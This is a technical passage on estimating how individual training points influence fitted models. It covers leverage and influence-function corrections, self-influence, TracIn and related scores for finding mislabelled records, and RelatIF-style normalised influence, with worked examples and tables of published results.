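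An auditor cannot always rely on influence estimates, even when the outlier has some residual left. Suppose the outlier is further out, at (100, 0), which might be a misplaced decimal point in the input. The slope is now −0.019, so the damage is about the same as before, but the leverage is 0.999, the residual is −0.10 and the training loss is 0.01. The influence formula predicts that deleting the point will raise the slope by 0.001, but deleting it actually raises the slope by 1.019. By estimated effect on the slope, the outlier now ranks fifth of the six points, behind four accurate records.

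In least squares, the rule that high-loss points have more influence can fail for a remote outlier, which can move the fit a lot while having a small residual and therefore a low loss. The influence estimate is proportional to the residual, so it can also be too small. Self-influence is proportional to the square of the residual, so it understates the effect even more. The exact formula is correct in all these cases because it divides by 1 − h, the same factor that made the residual small.

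### When the whole slope rests on one point

The exact formula also fails when h reaches 1. The best-known example is the fourth of four small data sets that Francis Anscombe constructed in 1973, with nearly identical means, variances and fitted lines, to persuade statisticians to plot their data. As listed by NIST, the American standards institute, it has ten points at x = 8, with labels from 5.25 to 8.84, and one at x = 19, with a label of 12.50.

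The mean input is 9 and Sxx is 110, so the leverage of the last point is 1/11 + 100/110 = 1, and the line has to pass through that point. At x = 8 the line passes through the average of the ten labels, 7.00, and its slope is 0.5. If the last label had been 1.50, the slope would have been −0.5, and the residual would still have been zero. Rodríguez, who fits the same data in Stata, notes that one could not estimate the regression without the last point, since every x would be the same.

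No score built on the residual can detect this. The training loss, the influence estimate and self-influence are all zero. The exact formula gives 0/0, so an auditor can at least see that something is wrong, and Cook cautions that his distance is undefined here for the same reason. The point with the highest loss is x = 8, y = 8.84, but deleting it changes the slope only from 0.500 to 0.518.

No score computed from these data could show whether 12.50 is a mistake, because no other record provides evidence about it. An auditor can, however, list the points with leverage near 1 alongside the influence scores and check them against their original source. Such points are easy to create by accident in a regression with many inputs. A column that is 1 for a single record and 0 for all the others is enough, since its coefficient is then fitted to that record alone.

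### As many parameters as data points

In the six-point example, only the remote record has high leverage. But in a model with many coefficients, ordinary points can have high leverage too, because the leverages of the n points add up to the number of coefficients, p, and so average p/n. With 1,000 points and 10 coefficients, the average leverage is 0.01, and a typical influence estimate is about 1% too small. With 500 coefficients, the average is 0.5, and a typical estimate is half what it should be.

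*Rescaled Influence Functions* (Rubinstein and Hopkins, 2025) estimates the effect of removing groups of points, and *Newfluence* (Zou, Auddy and colleagues, 2025) estimates the effect of removing one. Both start from a Newton step, an old correction to the influence function. The step approximates the training loss without the deleted points by a quadratic around the fitted parameters, then moves to the minimum of that quadratic. The only difference from an influence function is that the quadratic uses the curvature of the remaining data, so the deleted points' curvature no longer shrinks the estimated change.

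That would seem to require a new matrix inverse for each point. It doesn't in logistic regression, where a point with predicted probability π contributes c xxᵀ to the Hessian, with c = π(1 − π)/n. Define

h = c xᵀH⁻¹x.

Multiplying out shows that (H − c xxᵀ) H⁻¹x = (1 − h) x, so applying the inverse of the reduced Hessian to x gives H⁻¹x / (1 − h). The gradient of a logistic loss is a multiple of x, so the Newton step is the influence estimate divided by 1 − h, as in least squares. With squared loss, the same definition of h gives the ordinary leverage.

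In logistic regression the result is only approximate, because the curvature changes as the parameters move. The term π(1 − π) is largest at π = 0.5 and close to zero when the model is nearly certain. A point that the model classifies very confidently, rightly or wrongly, has little leverage in this sense, so the correction barely changes its score.

When parameters outnumber points, an unpenalised fit may have no unique solution. A penalty on the size of the parameters adds the curvature that the loss lacks, and it also keeps each point's leverage h below 1. A stronger penalty makes the leverages smaller, so less correction is needed.

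#### Removing groups of points

A Newton step for a group needs a new inverse for every group an auditor tries. A rescaled influence function avoids this by adding up the corrected effects of the group's members. The sum is quick to compute, and an auditor can find the group with the largest predicted effect by sorting the individual scores. But the sum ignores how the members affect one another, so it would fail if the data contained two copies of the outlier.

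Rubinstein and Hopkins tested the method on five two-class tasks, using logistic regression on features from standard methods of encoding images, text and sound.

| Task | Features | Training points | Features per point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog or fish (images) | 2,048 | 1,800 | 1.14 |
| Spam or not (emails) | 3,294 | 4,137 | 0.80 |
| Artificial or natural (sounds) | 512 | 1,600 | 0.32 |
| Cat or dog (images) | 2,048 | 9,600 | 0.21 |
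| Truck or car (images) | 2,048 | 9,600 | 0.21 |

The researchers removed groups of between 0.1% and 5% of the points from each training set. Some groups were random, some consisted of similar points, and some were drawn from the points with the highest influence scores. For each group, they refitted the model without it and compared the actual changes in test predictions, test loss and training loss with the estimates. Ordinary influence functions typically underestimated the changes. The rescaled estimates were close to the true values in nearly every comparison, though less close for the audio data.

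On a set of film reviews with 512 features and up to 40,000 training points, the two methods agreed when points far outnumbered features, and the ordinary estimates became less accurate as the training set shrank. On the dog and fish images, the ordinary estimates were accurate only under a strong penalty. The factor 1/(1 − h) predicts both results.

One of their tests is much like the six-point example. They took a test image of a truck or a car, gave it the wrong label, added it to the training set and fitted the model. They then estimated how much deleting the image would change the model's output for it. Ordinary influence functions tended to underestimate the change, and the rescaled ones came much closer. This improvement would be useful to an auditor looking for planted records, but Rubinstein and Hopkins do not expect the method to be a secure defence against deliberate poisoning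 in general.

They also prove a theoretical result and interpret it for least squares with random inputs. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the rescaled estimate stays close to the group Newton step as long as the group is much smaller than n/√p. An earlier guarantee for ordinary influence functions covers groups only up to about n/p². With n = 10,000 points and p = 100 parameters, these limits are 1,000 points and 1 point. Ordinary influence functions may do better in practice than their guarantee. The new result bounds the distance to a Newton step rather than to a refitted model, but for least squares the two are the same.

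#### Does the order survive?

It may not matter that every score is too small if an auditor only wants to know which records to read first. If all points had the same leverage, the ordinary scores would be too small by the same factor and their order would be correct. Rubinstein and Hopkins use this to explain why, in earlier work, influence estimates for groups were consistently too low but still tracked the true effects well. But the order can be wrong. On the cat and dog images, groups chosen in different ways had different factors, and the ordinary estimates ranked the groups incorrectly.

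Zou and colleagues directly measured how well estimated influence ranks individual training points. They simulated data for a penalised logistic regression with twice as many parameters as training points (500, 1,000 or 2,000 parameters for 250, 500 or 1,000 points). For each of 100 test points, they ranked the training points by true and by estimated influence on the test loss. They compared the two rankings using Kendall's τ, which is the share of pairs in the right order minus the share in the wrong order.

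With a weak penalty, τ was 0.88 for ordinary influence functions and between 0.99 and 1.00 for Newfluence. A τ of 0.88 means that ordinary influence functions put 94% of pairs in the right order, even though their typical score was only about a third of its true size. The scores were that small because the leverages added up to 0.344 times the number of parameters, an average of 0.69 per training point. With a penalty a thousand times as strong, the average leverage was about 0.05, and both methods ranked the points perfectly.

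The simulated inputs all came from the same bell-shaped distribution, so the experiment contained no remote outliers and the leverages probably differed little. These conditions favour ranking by ordinary scores. Real training sets may well contain a few records like (100, 0), whose leverage is far higher than that of the other records, and ordinary scores rank such records too low.

Newfluence also corrects the calculation of the change in test loss. An ordinary influence score multiplies the parameter shift by the gradient of the test loss, as if that loss were a straight line. Newfluence computes the test loss at the shifted parameters and subtracts the original loss. In the earlier example of five records with inputs 1, 2, 3, 4 and 10, the false record (4, 9) has a leverage of 0.20. Its ordinary score for a test example with input 2 and label 2 was −1.6, but the true change was −1. Dividing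 the score by 1 − 0.20 gives −2, which is further off, because the errors in the parameter shift and the straight-line approximation had partly cancelled. Subtracting the original test loss from the loss at the corrected parameters gives exactly −1.

The correction adds little computation in models of this kind, one product with H⁻¹ for each training point. It is harder to apply to large neural networks. Both methods need H⁻¹, which is infeasible to compute exactly at that scale, and the short formula for the correction relies on each point adding only a simple term to the Hessian. The theory in *Newfluence* assumes a convex loss and normally distributed inputs, and the experiments in both papers use logistic regression. How much the correction would improve scores for a deep network is an open question.

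In logistic regression, a small change to one training point can change a prediction. Koh and Liang trained a classifier on 1,800 images of dogs and fish, and it classified 591 test images correctly. They changed the prediction on 335 of these, one at a time, each by altering a single training image too slightly for anyone to see. Ambiguous or mislabelled training images were particularly effective to alter, which they attribute to the model's high loss on them.

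## Ranking points to find wrong labels and corrupted records

To find wrong records, an auditor fits the model to the data as they stand, gives each training point a single score, and sorts the points by score. A person then reads the records from the top of the list and corrects any errors. The auditor refits the model, scores the points again, and repeats the process until the reader stops finding errors or runs out of time.

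To test a score, researchers usually plant errors in clean data and plot the share of errors found against the share of records read. Suppose 100 of 1,000 records are wrong. Someone who reads in random order finds about 20 of them in the first 200 records, while a perfect score puts all 100 at the top. Many papers summarize the ranking with the AUC (area under the ROC curve), the probability that a randomly chosen wrong record scores higher than a randomly chosen correct one. Random order gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

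### Self-influence combines loss and leverage

Self-influence, gᵀH⁻¹g, estimates how much a point's own loss would rise if the point were removed from the training set. A correct record usually has others like it, so a model could predict its label fairly well without training on it. A wrong label lacks similar records that support it, so the model fits it only as far as training on that record changes the fit.

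In least squares, self-influence is proportional to h r², the leverage times the training loss. The table applies this to the six points, five on the line y = x and the outlier at (10, 0). The last column gives e², the squared error at each point of a line fitted without that point, where e = r/(1 − h).

| Point | Training loss r² | Leverage h | h r² | e² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 3.39 | 0.342 | 1.16 | 7.8 |
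| (1, 1) | 0.62 | 0.253 | 0.16 | 1.1 |
| (2, 2) | 0.07 | 0.195 | 0.01 | 0.1 |
| (3, 3) | 1.73 | 0.168 | 0.29 | 2.5 |
| (4, 4) | 5.61 | 0.174 | 0.97 | 8.2 |
| (10, 0) | 1.73 | 0.868 | 1.50 | 100 |

An auditor who checks records in order of loss reads two accurate ones, (4, 4) and (0, 0), before reaching the outlier. Self-influence ranks the outlier first, but only narrowly, because it still depends on the residual, which the outlier has made small. If the outlier is at (100, 0) instead, its self-influence falls to 0.01 and it ranks fifth of the six, even though its e² is 10,000. In least squares, e can be computed from r and h alone, so there is little reason to use self-influence instead of e². For other models, e² has no such simple formula, and self-influence is more useful.

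Self-influence can also help with models that fit no new parameters to the data. A tabular foundation model, for example, is a network trained in advance on many tables. To predict labels for a new table, it takes labelled rows as part of its input and keeps its parameters fixed. In *TICDA*, Benihaddadene, Bhan and colleagues (2026) extract the network's internal representation of each labelled row and fit a penalised linear regression from these representations to the labels. They then score each row by its leverage times its squared residual, h r², summed over the classes. They tested this score on 38 data sets with 20% of the labels changed, using at most 4,096 labelled rows from each.

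Benihaddadene and colleagues' score had an AUC of 0.89 with one foundation model and 0.88 with another. Deleting each row in turn and predicting again gave AUCs of 0.80 and 0.90, and took at least a hundred times as long. The researchers compared their score with four other methods but not with a ranking by the residual alone, so the results don't show how much the leverage contributes.

### The spam experiment

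The best-known comparison of self-influence with loss is Koh and Liang's experiment on Enron1, a set of spam and ordinary emails. They flipped the labels of a random 10% of the 4,147 training emails and fitted a logistic regression to the word counts. They then simulated a reader who checks a given fraction of the emails, in order of self-influence, in order of training loss, or at random, and corrects every flipped label found. They repeated this 40 times with different flips and also measured accuracy on 1,035 test emails. Self-influence found the flipped labels faster than loss, and both beat random order.

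The formula for logistic regression shows how the two rankings can differ. Self-influence is

(1 − exp(−loss))² × xᵀH⁻¹x,

where the first factor is the square of the loss factor, which levels off once the model clearly misclassifies a point. Among clearly misclassified emails, the order of self-influence therefore depends mostly on how unusual the words are, while a ranking by loss would continue to sort them by how confident the model is.

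The experiment is a favourable case for the theory because the model is convex and the errors are random. It is still often cited as a reason to prefer self-influence. *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions* (2025), for instance, describes self-influence as better grounded in theory than simple heuristics such as the size of the loss. Later experiments on neural networks give much less reason to prefer it.

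### TracIn adds up gradients during training

Influence functions need H⁻¹ and a model at the minimum of its training loss. For a deep network, H⁻¹ is rarely available and training rarely reaches the minimum. *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent* (Pruthi, Liu and colleagues, 2020) presents TracIn, a method that avoids both requirements by following the model through training.

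Training changes the parameters in many small steps. A step that uses point z moves them by −η g(z), where η is the step size and g(z) is the loss gradient at that moment. To a first approximation, this lowers the loss on another example z′ by η g(z)·g(z′). TracIn adds up these reductions over every step that uses z. In practice nobody stores every step, so the usual version relies on checkpoints, copies of the parameters saved during training:

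TracIn(z, z′) = Σᵢ ηᵢ gᵢ(z) · gᵢ(z′),

where i runs over the checkpoints. When z′ is z itself, the score is a weighted sum of the squared lengths of z's gradients.

The derivation works best when each step uses a single example. Real training uses batches, and Hammoudeh and Lowd point out that dividing a batch's effect equally among its examples doesn't distinguish those that improved the prediction from those that made it worse. The checkpoint formula uses each point's own gradient instead of an equal share, but it only approximates what happened in the run.

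Using several checkpoints helps because a large network can eventually fit its wrong labels. Suppose a wrong label has a loss factor of 0.9 early in training and 0.01 at the end, while a correct one has 0.2 and 0.01. The final loss factors are the same, but if the two points are otherwise alike, the sum of squares over both checkpoints is about 0.81 for the wrong label and 0.04 for the correct one.

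Pruthi and colleagues tested TracIn on CIFAR-10, a set of 50,000 small training photographs in ten classes. They trained a network on the correct labels, then replaced the labels of 10% of the images with the wrong class that this network rated most likely. This makes the errors more plausible than random ones. A new network trained on the altered data reached 99.6% accuracy on its training labels, so it had fitted nearly all the errors. Using gradients from the last layer only, TracIn put more than 80% of the wrong labels in the first 20% of the ranking, so someone who checked those 10,000 images would find over 4,000 of the 5,000 errors.

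Influence functions, also restricted to the last layer, found fewer than half of the errors by that point. The representer point method, which expresses a prediction as a weighted sum over training points, also found fewer than half. TracIn also did best on the MNIST dataset of handwritten digits. Neither test included a ranking by loss.

The choice of checkpoints affects which errors turn up. In the CIFAR-10 run, an early checkpoint exposed more mislabelled deer and frogs, and a later one exposed more mislabelled trucks, probably because the network learned the classes at different times. Pruthi and colleagues recommend checkpoints from periods when the loss is falling steadily. After training has converged, the gradients are so small that a further checkpoint adds little.

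The advantage over influence functions may be smaller on easier data. *f-INE* (2025) tested several scores on MNIST with 20% of the labels changed at random. Its own score matched TracIn and found only 3.8% more of the errors than influence functions on average.

### Comparing a point with clean examples of each class

Auditors who have a small set of records they know to be correct can score each training point by its effect on the average loss over that set. Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues (2023), in *Class based Influence Functions for Error Detection*, argue that this average hides much of the evidence, and propose a simple change.

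The argument uses the gradient of a network's last layer. For two points, the dot product of these gradients equals the dot product of the points' features multiplied by the dot product of their output errors. The features are the values that enter the last layer. The output errors are the predicted probabilities minus the recorded label, where the label is written as a list of 0s and a single 1.

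Averaging over all classes can make a wrong label look harmless. Suppose a model with ten classes gives every clean example a probability of 0.9 for its own class and divides the rest equally among the others. A cat is mislabelled as a dog, and the model still gives it a probability of 0.9 of being a cat. The dot product of its output errors with those of a clean example is −0.10 for a cat, +0.11 for a dog, and about −0.001 for any other class. If the features were equally similar across classes, the average would be exactly zero. In practice the photograph resembles cats more than dogs, so the average is usually somewhat negative, but the score for cats alone is a much clearer signal.

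Because the auditor doesn't know the true class, Nguyen and colleagues average the scores separately for each class and keep the lowest average. This takes no more gradient products than the ordinary average, but it requires clean examples, of which they used 50 per class.

Nguyen and colleagues tested the method on film reviews, pairs of sentences, pairs of computer programs and named entities in news text. In the first three, they gave between 5% and 20% of the examples a random wrong label. In the news text, they altered 30% of the phrases in 30% of the sentences. The method made influence functions, TracIn and the plain gradient product more accurate at finding errors, and less variable between runs. The paper plots these accuracies but doesn't list them. The method didn't help a score based on the angle between gradients, which ignores their length. Nguyen and colleagues explain that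 examples with wrong labels tend to have longer gradients, so length is evidence of an error.

The method also depends on the model still treating the mislabelled cat as a cat. Nguyen and colleagues scored the points using the model from the epoch (one pass through the training data) that gave the best accuracy on separate validation data. A network trained for much longer might have fitted the wrong labels, which would make the gradients for those points very small.

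### Outliers among the gradients

Another way to avoid the Hessian is to look for unusual gradients. In *Outlier Gradient Analysis*, Chhabra, Li and colleagues (2025) observe that a training point's influence score on a fixed set of examples is a product of three terms, and that only one of them, the point's own gradient, differs between training points. They assume that harmful points are a small minority and conclude that these points should have outlier gradients.

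The method computes each training point's gradient, usually for the last layer only, and runs one of three ordinary outlier detectors on the gradients. The first is an isolation forest, which divides the gradients by repeated random cuts and flags the points that are separated from the rest after only a few cuts. The other two flag the points with the longest gradients, each using a different measure of length. The auditor chooses in advance how many points to flag.

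The reasoning is incomplete because a gradient can be unusual without being harmful. The sign of an influence score depends on the gradient's direction relative to the other two terms, and a rare but correct record can also have a large gradient.

In a small test with 250 training points, 20 of them mislabelled, the isolation forest correctly classified 96% of the points as mislabelled or not. The two length rules reached 98%, and exact influence functions 90%. Flagging nothing would score 92%, so the length rules improved on that by only six percentage points, and exact influence functions did worse.

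Chhabra and colleagues also used CIFAR-10N and CIFAR-100N, versions of two photograph collections labelled by paid annotators. CIFAR-10N offers several sets of labels with different error rates. For each method, they removed the 5% of training images it ranked worst, retrained the network, and measured its accuracy on correctly labelled test images. One of the rival methods, self-confidence, ranks images by the probability the model gives the recorded label, which produces the same order as ranking by loss.

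| Images removed by | CIFAR-10N, 9% wrong | CIFAR-10N, 17% wrong | CIFAR-10N, 40% wrong | CIFAR-100N, 40% wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing removed | 90.87 | 89.17 | 82.27 | 57.36 |
| Self-confidence (loss) | 91.38 | 90.09 | 83.65 | 60.51 |
| Self-influence | 92.07 | 89.58 | 83.01 | 59.48 |
| Isolation forest | 91.36 | 90.20 | 83.72 | 60.99 |
| Gradient length (L1) | 91.86 | 90.66 | 84.20 | 60.32 |
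| Gradient length (L2) | 92.21 | 90.25 | 82.99 | 61.40 |

A gradient detector has the best result in each column, but which one varies, and an auditor would have to choose before seeing the results. The isolation forest is within half a percentage point of the loss ranking in every column, and the loss ranking beats this version of self-influence in three of the four. The test also provides little evidence about finding most of the errors, because when 40% of 50,000 labels are wrong, removing 2,500 images can eliminate at most an eighth of the wrong labels.

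### When is the extra computation worth it?

Li, Fan and colleagues (2026) compare several methods more directly in a preliminary paper, *Find, Count and Fix Wrong Labels from a Trained Model*. They trained image classifiers for 40 epochs, by which time the networks had fitted 99% to 100% of their wrong labels in most settings. They then scored 5,000 training images with each method. Their self-influence is TracIn with a single checkpoint, so it contains no Hessian. The table gives the AUC for one of their two networks.

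| Score | CIFAR-10N, 9% wrong | CIFAR-10N, 40% wrong | CIFAR-10, 60% random errors | CIFAR-100N, 40% wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss, final model | 0.880 | 0.757 | 0.757 | 0.799 |
| Self-influence, final model | 0.881 | 0.747 | 0.734 | 0.797 |
| TracIn, five checkpoints | 0.987 | 0.934 | 0.842 | 0.920 |
| Loss after two epochs | 0.990 | 0.980 | 0.992 | 0.932 |
| Label swap, final model | 0.958 | 0.965 | 0.995 | 0.912 |

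Self-influence computed on the final model ranks points no better than loss does. TracIn is much better than either, but most of its advantage seems to come from the early checkpoints. The loss after two epochs, which needs no gradients, matches or beats TracIn in all but one of the eight settings that Li and colleagues compared in this way, and TracIn leads by only 0.001 in that one. An auditor who has the data but no saved checkpoints could probably train a fresh network for two epochs, about a twentieth of the full run, and sort the points by loss.

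The early loss works because a network tends to learn the common pattern before it fits individual exceptions. A related approach measures each point's loss with a model trained without that point, as e² does for a line. Confident learning, an established method for finding label errors, does this by training several models, each on part of the data. With four extra models, it had a mean AUC of 0.969 over 11 sets of image labels.

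If only the final model is available, extra computation on gradients can help find wrong labels. Li and colleagues propose the label-swap audit in the last row of the table. For each image, it calculates how the gradient is distributed over the network's parameters, ignoring its overall size. It then compares this pattern with the average pattern for each class and flags the image if another label would make the pattern fit better. When a network fits a wrong label, the gradient shrinks, but the pattern largely remains. Label swap had a mean AUC of 0.958 on the 11 sets, not significantly different from that of confident learning. It took 14 seconds for 5,000 images, compared with about 23 minutes for the four extra models. Of the images it flagged, 94% had wrong labels, compared with 75% of an equal number chosen by the final model's loss.

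The choice of method matters more when annotators confuse similar classes. Li and colleagues simulated this by moving 40% of the labels in each class of CIFAR-100 to a related class. The AUC of the final loss fell to 0.59, compared with 0.69 for confident learning and 0.94 for label swap. Every method performed worse on text. Over nine combinations of language model and data set, the mean AUC was 0.56 for both loss and self-influence, 0.72 for label swap and 0.76 for TracIn. TracIn's extra gradient computations may therefore be worthwhile on text if the checkpoints exist.

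Li and colleagues proposed label swap, so their finding that it performs best needs independent confirmation. Their comparison of loss with TracIn is easier to trust because they developed neither method.

These experiments all altered labels but not inputs. A mistyped input, such as the 166 kg in Davis's data, can give a record both high leverage and a small residual. A score that includes leverage should help most with such records. For a regression on a table of measurements, leverage takes very little computation, so an auditor should include it.

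### Correct records that score high

A high score can also come from an accurate record that is hard to predict, and the formula can't distinguish a rare but accurate record from a mistake. If only a few training points resemble the record, the model may fit it badly, which raises the loss. Having few similar points also means that the data only weakly constrains the parameters in the record's direction, which raises the other part of self-influence.

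*Detecting labeling bias using influence functions* (2026) flipped some training labels and listed the ten most harmful training points for one misclassified test image. On MNIST, all ten had flipped labels. On CheXpert, a collection of chest X-rays, only three did, and the others included scans with odd patterns or artefacts. Some of those scans may deserve attention for other reasons. The scores measured the effect on a test image, not self-influence, but an auditor would have the same problem of telling wrong labels from unusual images.

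Other high-scoring records are ambiguous, such as Koh and Liang's photograph of a dog and a fish, for which either label would be defensible. The auditor should decide how to handle such cases before anyone starts reading the records, or two readers will treat them differently.

Early scoring also produces false alarms, because the network hasn't yet learned the harder classes. On CIFAR-100 with its original labels, which Li and colleagues treat as clean, label swap flagged 9% of the images after two epochs and 1% after 40. On Food-101N, a set of photographs of 101 dishes labelled by web search, fewer than half of the images flagged after two epochs had wrong labels. About three quarters of those flagged after 40 epochs did, but they included fewer of the dataset's errors. An auditor may therefore prefer the early list if there are enough people to check it, and the later list otherwise.

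Errors can also raise the scores of the correct records around them. Among the six points, (0, 0) has the second-highest self-influence only because the outlier has pulled the line away from it. Correcting the outlier to (10, 10) makes every residual zero, so (0, 0) no longer looks suspect. This is a good reason to check records in small batches and refit the model after each. When Benihaddadene and colleagues removed suspect rows 5% at a time, recalculating the scores after each removal gave more accurate predictions than using the original ranking throughout.

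There is no agreed rule for how far down the list to check. Chhabra and colleagues acknowledge that their method requires choosing how many points to flag, and that this choice is difficult. An auditor can at least count the errors in each batch. If the first 100 records contain 60 errors and the next 100 contain 8, the auditor can estimate how much checking each error found in another 100 would take. The count may fall only because the score has missed the remaining errors, so it also helps to check a few dozen records drawn at random from the rest of the list.

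## Explaining one prediction without returning the same outliers

When an auditor ranks training points by their estimated effect on the loss for one prediction, the top of the list often contains the same few points as it does for many other predictions. The model fits those points badly.

The five-record example with one false label, at (4, 9), shows this on a small scale. The false record raises the whole line, by an estimated 0.8 at every input. No other record has as large an estimated effect on any prediction between x = −4.3 and x = 9. An auditor who asks about a prediction at x = 0 and then about one at x = 8 gets the same record both times. The answer is correct, because this record makes both predictions too high, but it isn't specific to either prediction.

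Barshan, Brunet and Dziugaite (2020), in *RelatIF*, found the same pattern in image classifiers. They fitted a logistic regression to MNIST and looked up the most helpful training image for each of 10,000 test images. Only 2,704 different training images came up, and the model gave their recorded labels an average probability of just 0.17. They argue that such images help someone debugging the model but poorly explain a prediction to the person who receives it. Their alternative, RelatIF (for "relative influence"), divides a point's influence on one prediction by a measure of its effect on the whole model. It is a form of normalised influence, a term that also covers dividing an influence score by the size of the point's gradient.

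### Long parameter changes reach many predictions

The influence score is proportional to the dot product of the training point's parameter change, H⁻¹g, and the test example's gradient, g_test. This dot product equals the product of the two vectors' lengths times the cosine of the angle between them. For a given test example, g_test is the same for every training point, so a training point can score high because its parameter change points along g_test or simply because its parameter change is large.

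Length can outweigh direction. An arrow ten times as long as the others has a larger dot product with g_test than a perfectly aligned one whenever its angle to g_test is below 84°, because the cosine of 84° is just over 0.1. Suppose an outlier moves the parameters by (6, 8), a length of 10, while two typical points move them by (1, 0) and (0, 1). Let one test gradient be (1, 0.1) and another (0.1, 1). The outlier's dot products with them are 6.8 and 8.6, while those of the typical points are at most 1. Yet each test gradient is within 6° of a typical point's arrow, and the outlier's arrow is 47° from the first gradient and 31° from the second.

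Outliers tend to shift the fitted parameters a lot, either because their loss is high or because the other training points constrain the model little in their direction. In a two-dimensional example by Barshan and colleagues, the most influential training point for any test input was always one of the same six high-loss points. With their normalised score, 66 different points ranked first for at least one test input.

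### Two ways to limit a point's overall effect

RelatIF gives every training point the same limit on how much it may change the model, and ranks the points by how much they could change the test loss within that limit.

The limit can apply to the parameters. Changing a point's weight by ε moves the parameters by −ε H⁻¹g and the test loss by −ε g_testᵀH⁻¹g. If the parameters may move by a distance of at most δ, then

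|ε| ≤ δ / ‖H⁻¹g‖,

where ‖ ‖ stands for the length of a vector. The estimated change in test loss is proportional to ε, so it is largest at the limit, where its size is

δ |g_testᵀH⁻¹g| / ‖H⁻¹g‖.

Since δ is the same for every training point, we can drop it without changing the ranking, which leaves the ordinary influence divided by the length of the parameter change. Dividing by the length of g_test as well gives the cosine of the angle between the two arrows and doesn't change the ranking either. In the example above, the outlier's cosines are 0.68 and 0.86, and the typical point closest to each test gradient has a cosine of 0.995.

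The limit can instead apply to the losses. This version is for models that output probabilities and have the loss −log p. Imagine drawing new labels for the training inputs at random, using the model's own probabilities. The limit then applies to the average squared change in loss over these imagined examples. For an example z′ with gradient g′, the estimated change is −ε g′ᵀF⁻¹g. Here F is the average of g′g′ᵀ over the draws, called the Fisher information matrix, and it takes the place of H. The two matrices are roughly equal when the model's probabilities are about right. Squaring the change and averaging gives

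ε² gᵀF⁻¹ F F⁻¹g = ε² gᵀF⁻¹g,

which is ε² times the point's self-influence. Keeping this below δ² means that |ε| can be at most δ divided by the square root of the self-influence, so the score is

g_testᵀF⁻¹g / √(gᵀF⁻¹g).

Apart from a factor that depends only on the test example, this is also a cosine, taken between the two gradients after a change of coordinates that makes the resistance equal in every direction. Barshan and colleagues also derive it by limiting the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far the reweighted model's probabilities depart from the original model's.

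Least squares fits this description if the errors follow a normal distribution. For the test example with input 2 and label 2, the five records get these scores:

| Record | Residual | Influence score | Cosine (limit on losses) |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | −1 | 0.64 | 0.98 |
| (2, 2) | −1 | 0.56 | 1.00 |
| (3, 3) | −1 | 0.48 | 0.97 |
| (4, 9) | 4 | −1.60 | −0.85 |
| (10, 10) | −1 | −0.08 | −0.08 |

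Normalising puts the accurate record with the same input at the top and moves the false record from first to fourth in size. For a test example at x = 10, the record (10, 10) would be at the top instead. The false record keeps its negative sign, so the auditor can still see that it is harmful.

The version that limits the parameter change has a weakness, because its results depend on how we write the model. We can describe a line by its slope and its height at x = 0, or by its slope and its height at x = 4. The lines and all the scores in the table stay the same. But if we limit the parameter change for this test example, the false record ranks first in size when we use the height at x = 0 and fourth when we use the height at x = 4. This matters less if limiting the parameters and limiting the losses return much the same points, as they did in Barshan and colleagues' comparison on MNIST.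 Where they disagree, limiting the losses seems safer.

In a model with one output, normalising removes the size of the loss factor but keeps its sign. The gradient is g = s v, where s is the loss factor. The score has s in its numerator and |s| in its denominator, so s affects the score only through its sign, which separates helpful points from harmful ones. If we keep the fitted logistic regression fixed and flip one training label, that point's normalised score changes sign but not size. *A Bayesian Information-Theoretic Approach to Data Attribution* (Tailor, Felicioni and Ciosek, 2026) works through the version based on self-influence and concludes that the score doesn't depend on the training label, which is true only of the score's size.

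### What RelatIF returned

In 2020, Barshan and colleagues tested RelatIF on models that are tiny by today's standards. Their network for CIFAR-10 had 24,234 parameters and classified 73% of test images correctly. For each of 10,000 test images per dataset, they listed the five most helpful training images. For 100 of the MNIST test images, they also deleted the most helpful training image and retrained the model.

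| | Plain influence | RelatIF, limit on parameters | RelatIF, limit on losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, distinct images in the lists | 4,869 | 26,381 | 26,550 |
| CIFAR-10, mean probability of their labels | 0.511 | 0.910 | 0.920 |
| MNIST, distinct images in the lists | 4,984 | 29,317 | 30,431 |
| MNIST, mean probability of their labels | 0.268 | 0.922 | 0.930 |
| MNIST, parameter change after deletion | 0.039 | 0.004 | 0.004 |
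| MNIST, overall change in training losses | 0.879 | 0.080 | 0.068 |
| MNIST, change in the test loss | 0.0106 | 0.0084 | 0.0086 |

The variety of the lists is weak evidence on its own, because randomly chosen lists would be even more varied without explaining any prediction. Picking five of CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images at random for each test image would produce about 31,600 distinct images, more than RelatIF did.

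The retraining results are more persuasive. Deleting RelatIF's top image changed the test loss about 80% as much as deleting the top image under plain influence, a difference within the margin of error, but it changed the parameters only a tenth as much. So RelatIF's top images affected the prediction without much affecting the rest of the model. Deleting the training image with the most similar pixels changed the test loss by only 0.0048. In the CIFAR-10 network, at most 6% of RelatIF's choices were among the test image's nearest neighbours by pixel distance, compared with 26% to 35% in the simpler MNIST model.

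Barshan and colleagues compared plain influence with RelatIF on a network they trained to guess the language of a surname. For the Russian name Vasyukov, plain influence returned Russian names that the model had mistaken for Japanese, such as Nasikan and Jugai. RelatIF returned Gasyukov, Tzarakov and other Russian names ending in "kov". Most people would probably find RelatIF's names a better explanation, but Barshan and colleagues did not test this on users, and they say a proper comparison would need a large user study.

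### Scaling gradients to unit length

RelatIF takes more computation than plain influence because it also needs ‖H⁻¹g‖ or the self-influence of every training point. For their larger models, Barshan and colleagues computed these in advance, using an approximate Hessian that ignores interactions between blocks of parameters.

A simpler remedy leaves out the Hessian and divides each gradient by its own length:

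g_testᵀg / (‖g_test‖ ‖g‖).

This takes little more computation than a dot product of gradients, but it has the same faults because it also leaves out H. In the earlier example with two pixels, the dot product of the images had the wrong sign. Scaling both images to unit length reduces it from 0.4 to 0.38 but leaves the sign wrong, because dividing by a length can't change a sign.

In a neural network, some layers may have much larger gradients than others, and they then determine the cosine almost alone. Suppose that in both the training and the test gradient, one layer's part has length 10 and another's has length 1. The overall cosine is (100c₁ + c₂)/101, where c₁ and c₂ are the cosines within the two layers. The layer with the smaller gradient contributes about 1% of the weight. Layer-by-layer normalisation divides each layer's part of the gradient by that part's own length, and then adds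 up the cosines:

Σₗ g_test,ₗᵀgₗ / (‖g_test,ₗ‖ ‖gₗ‖),

where l runs over the layers. Every layer now has the same weight. That is an improvement if the small gradients carry information, but it makes the score noisier if they don't.

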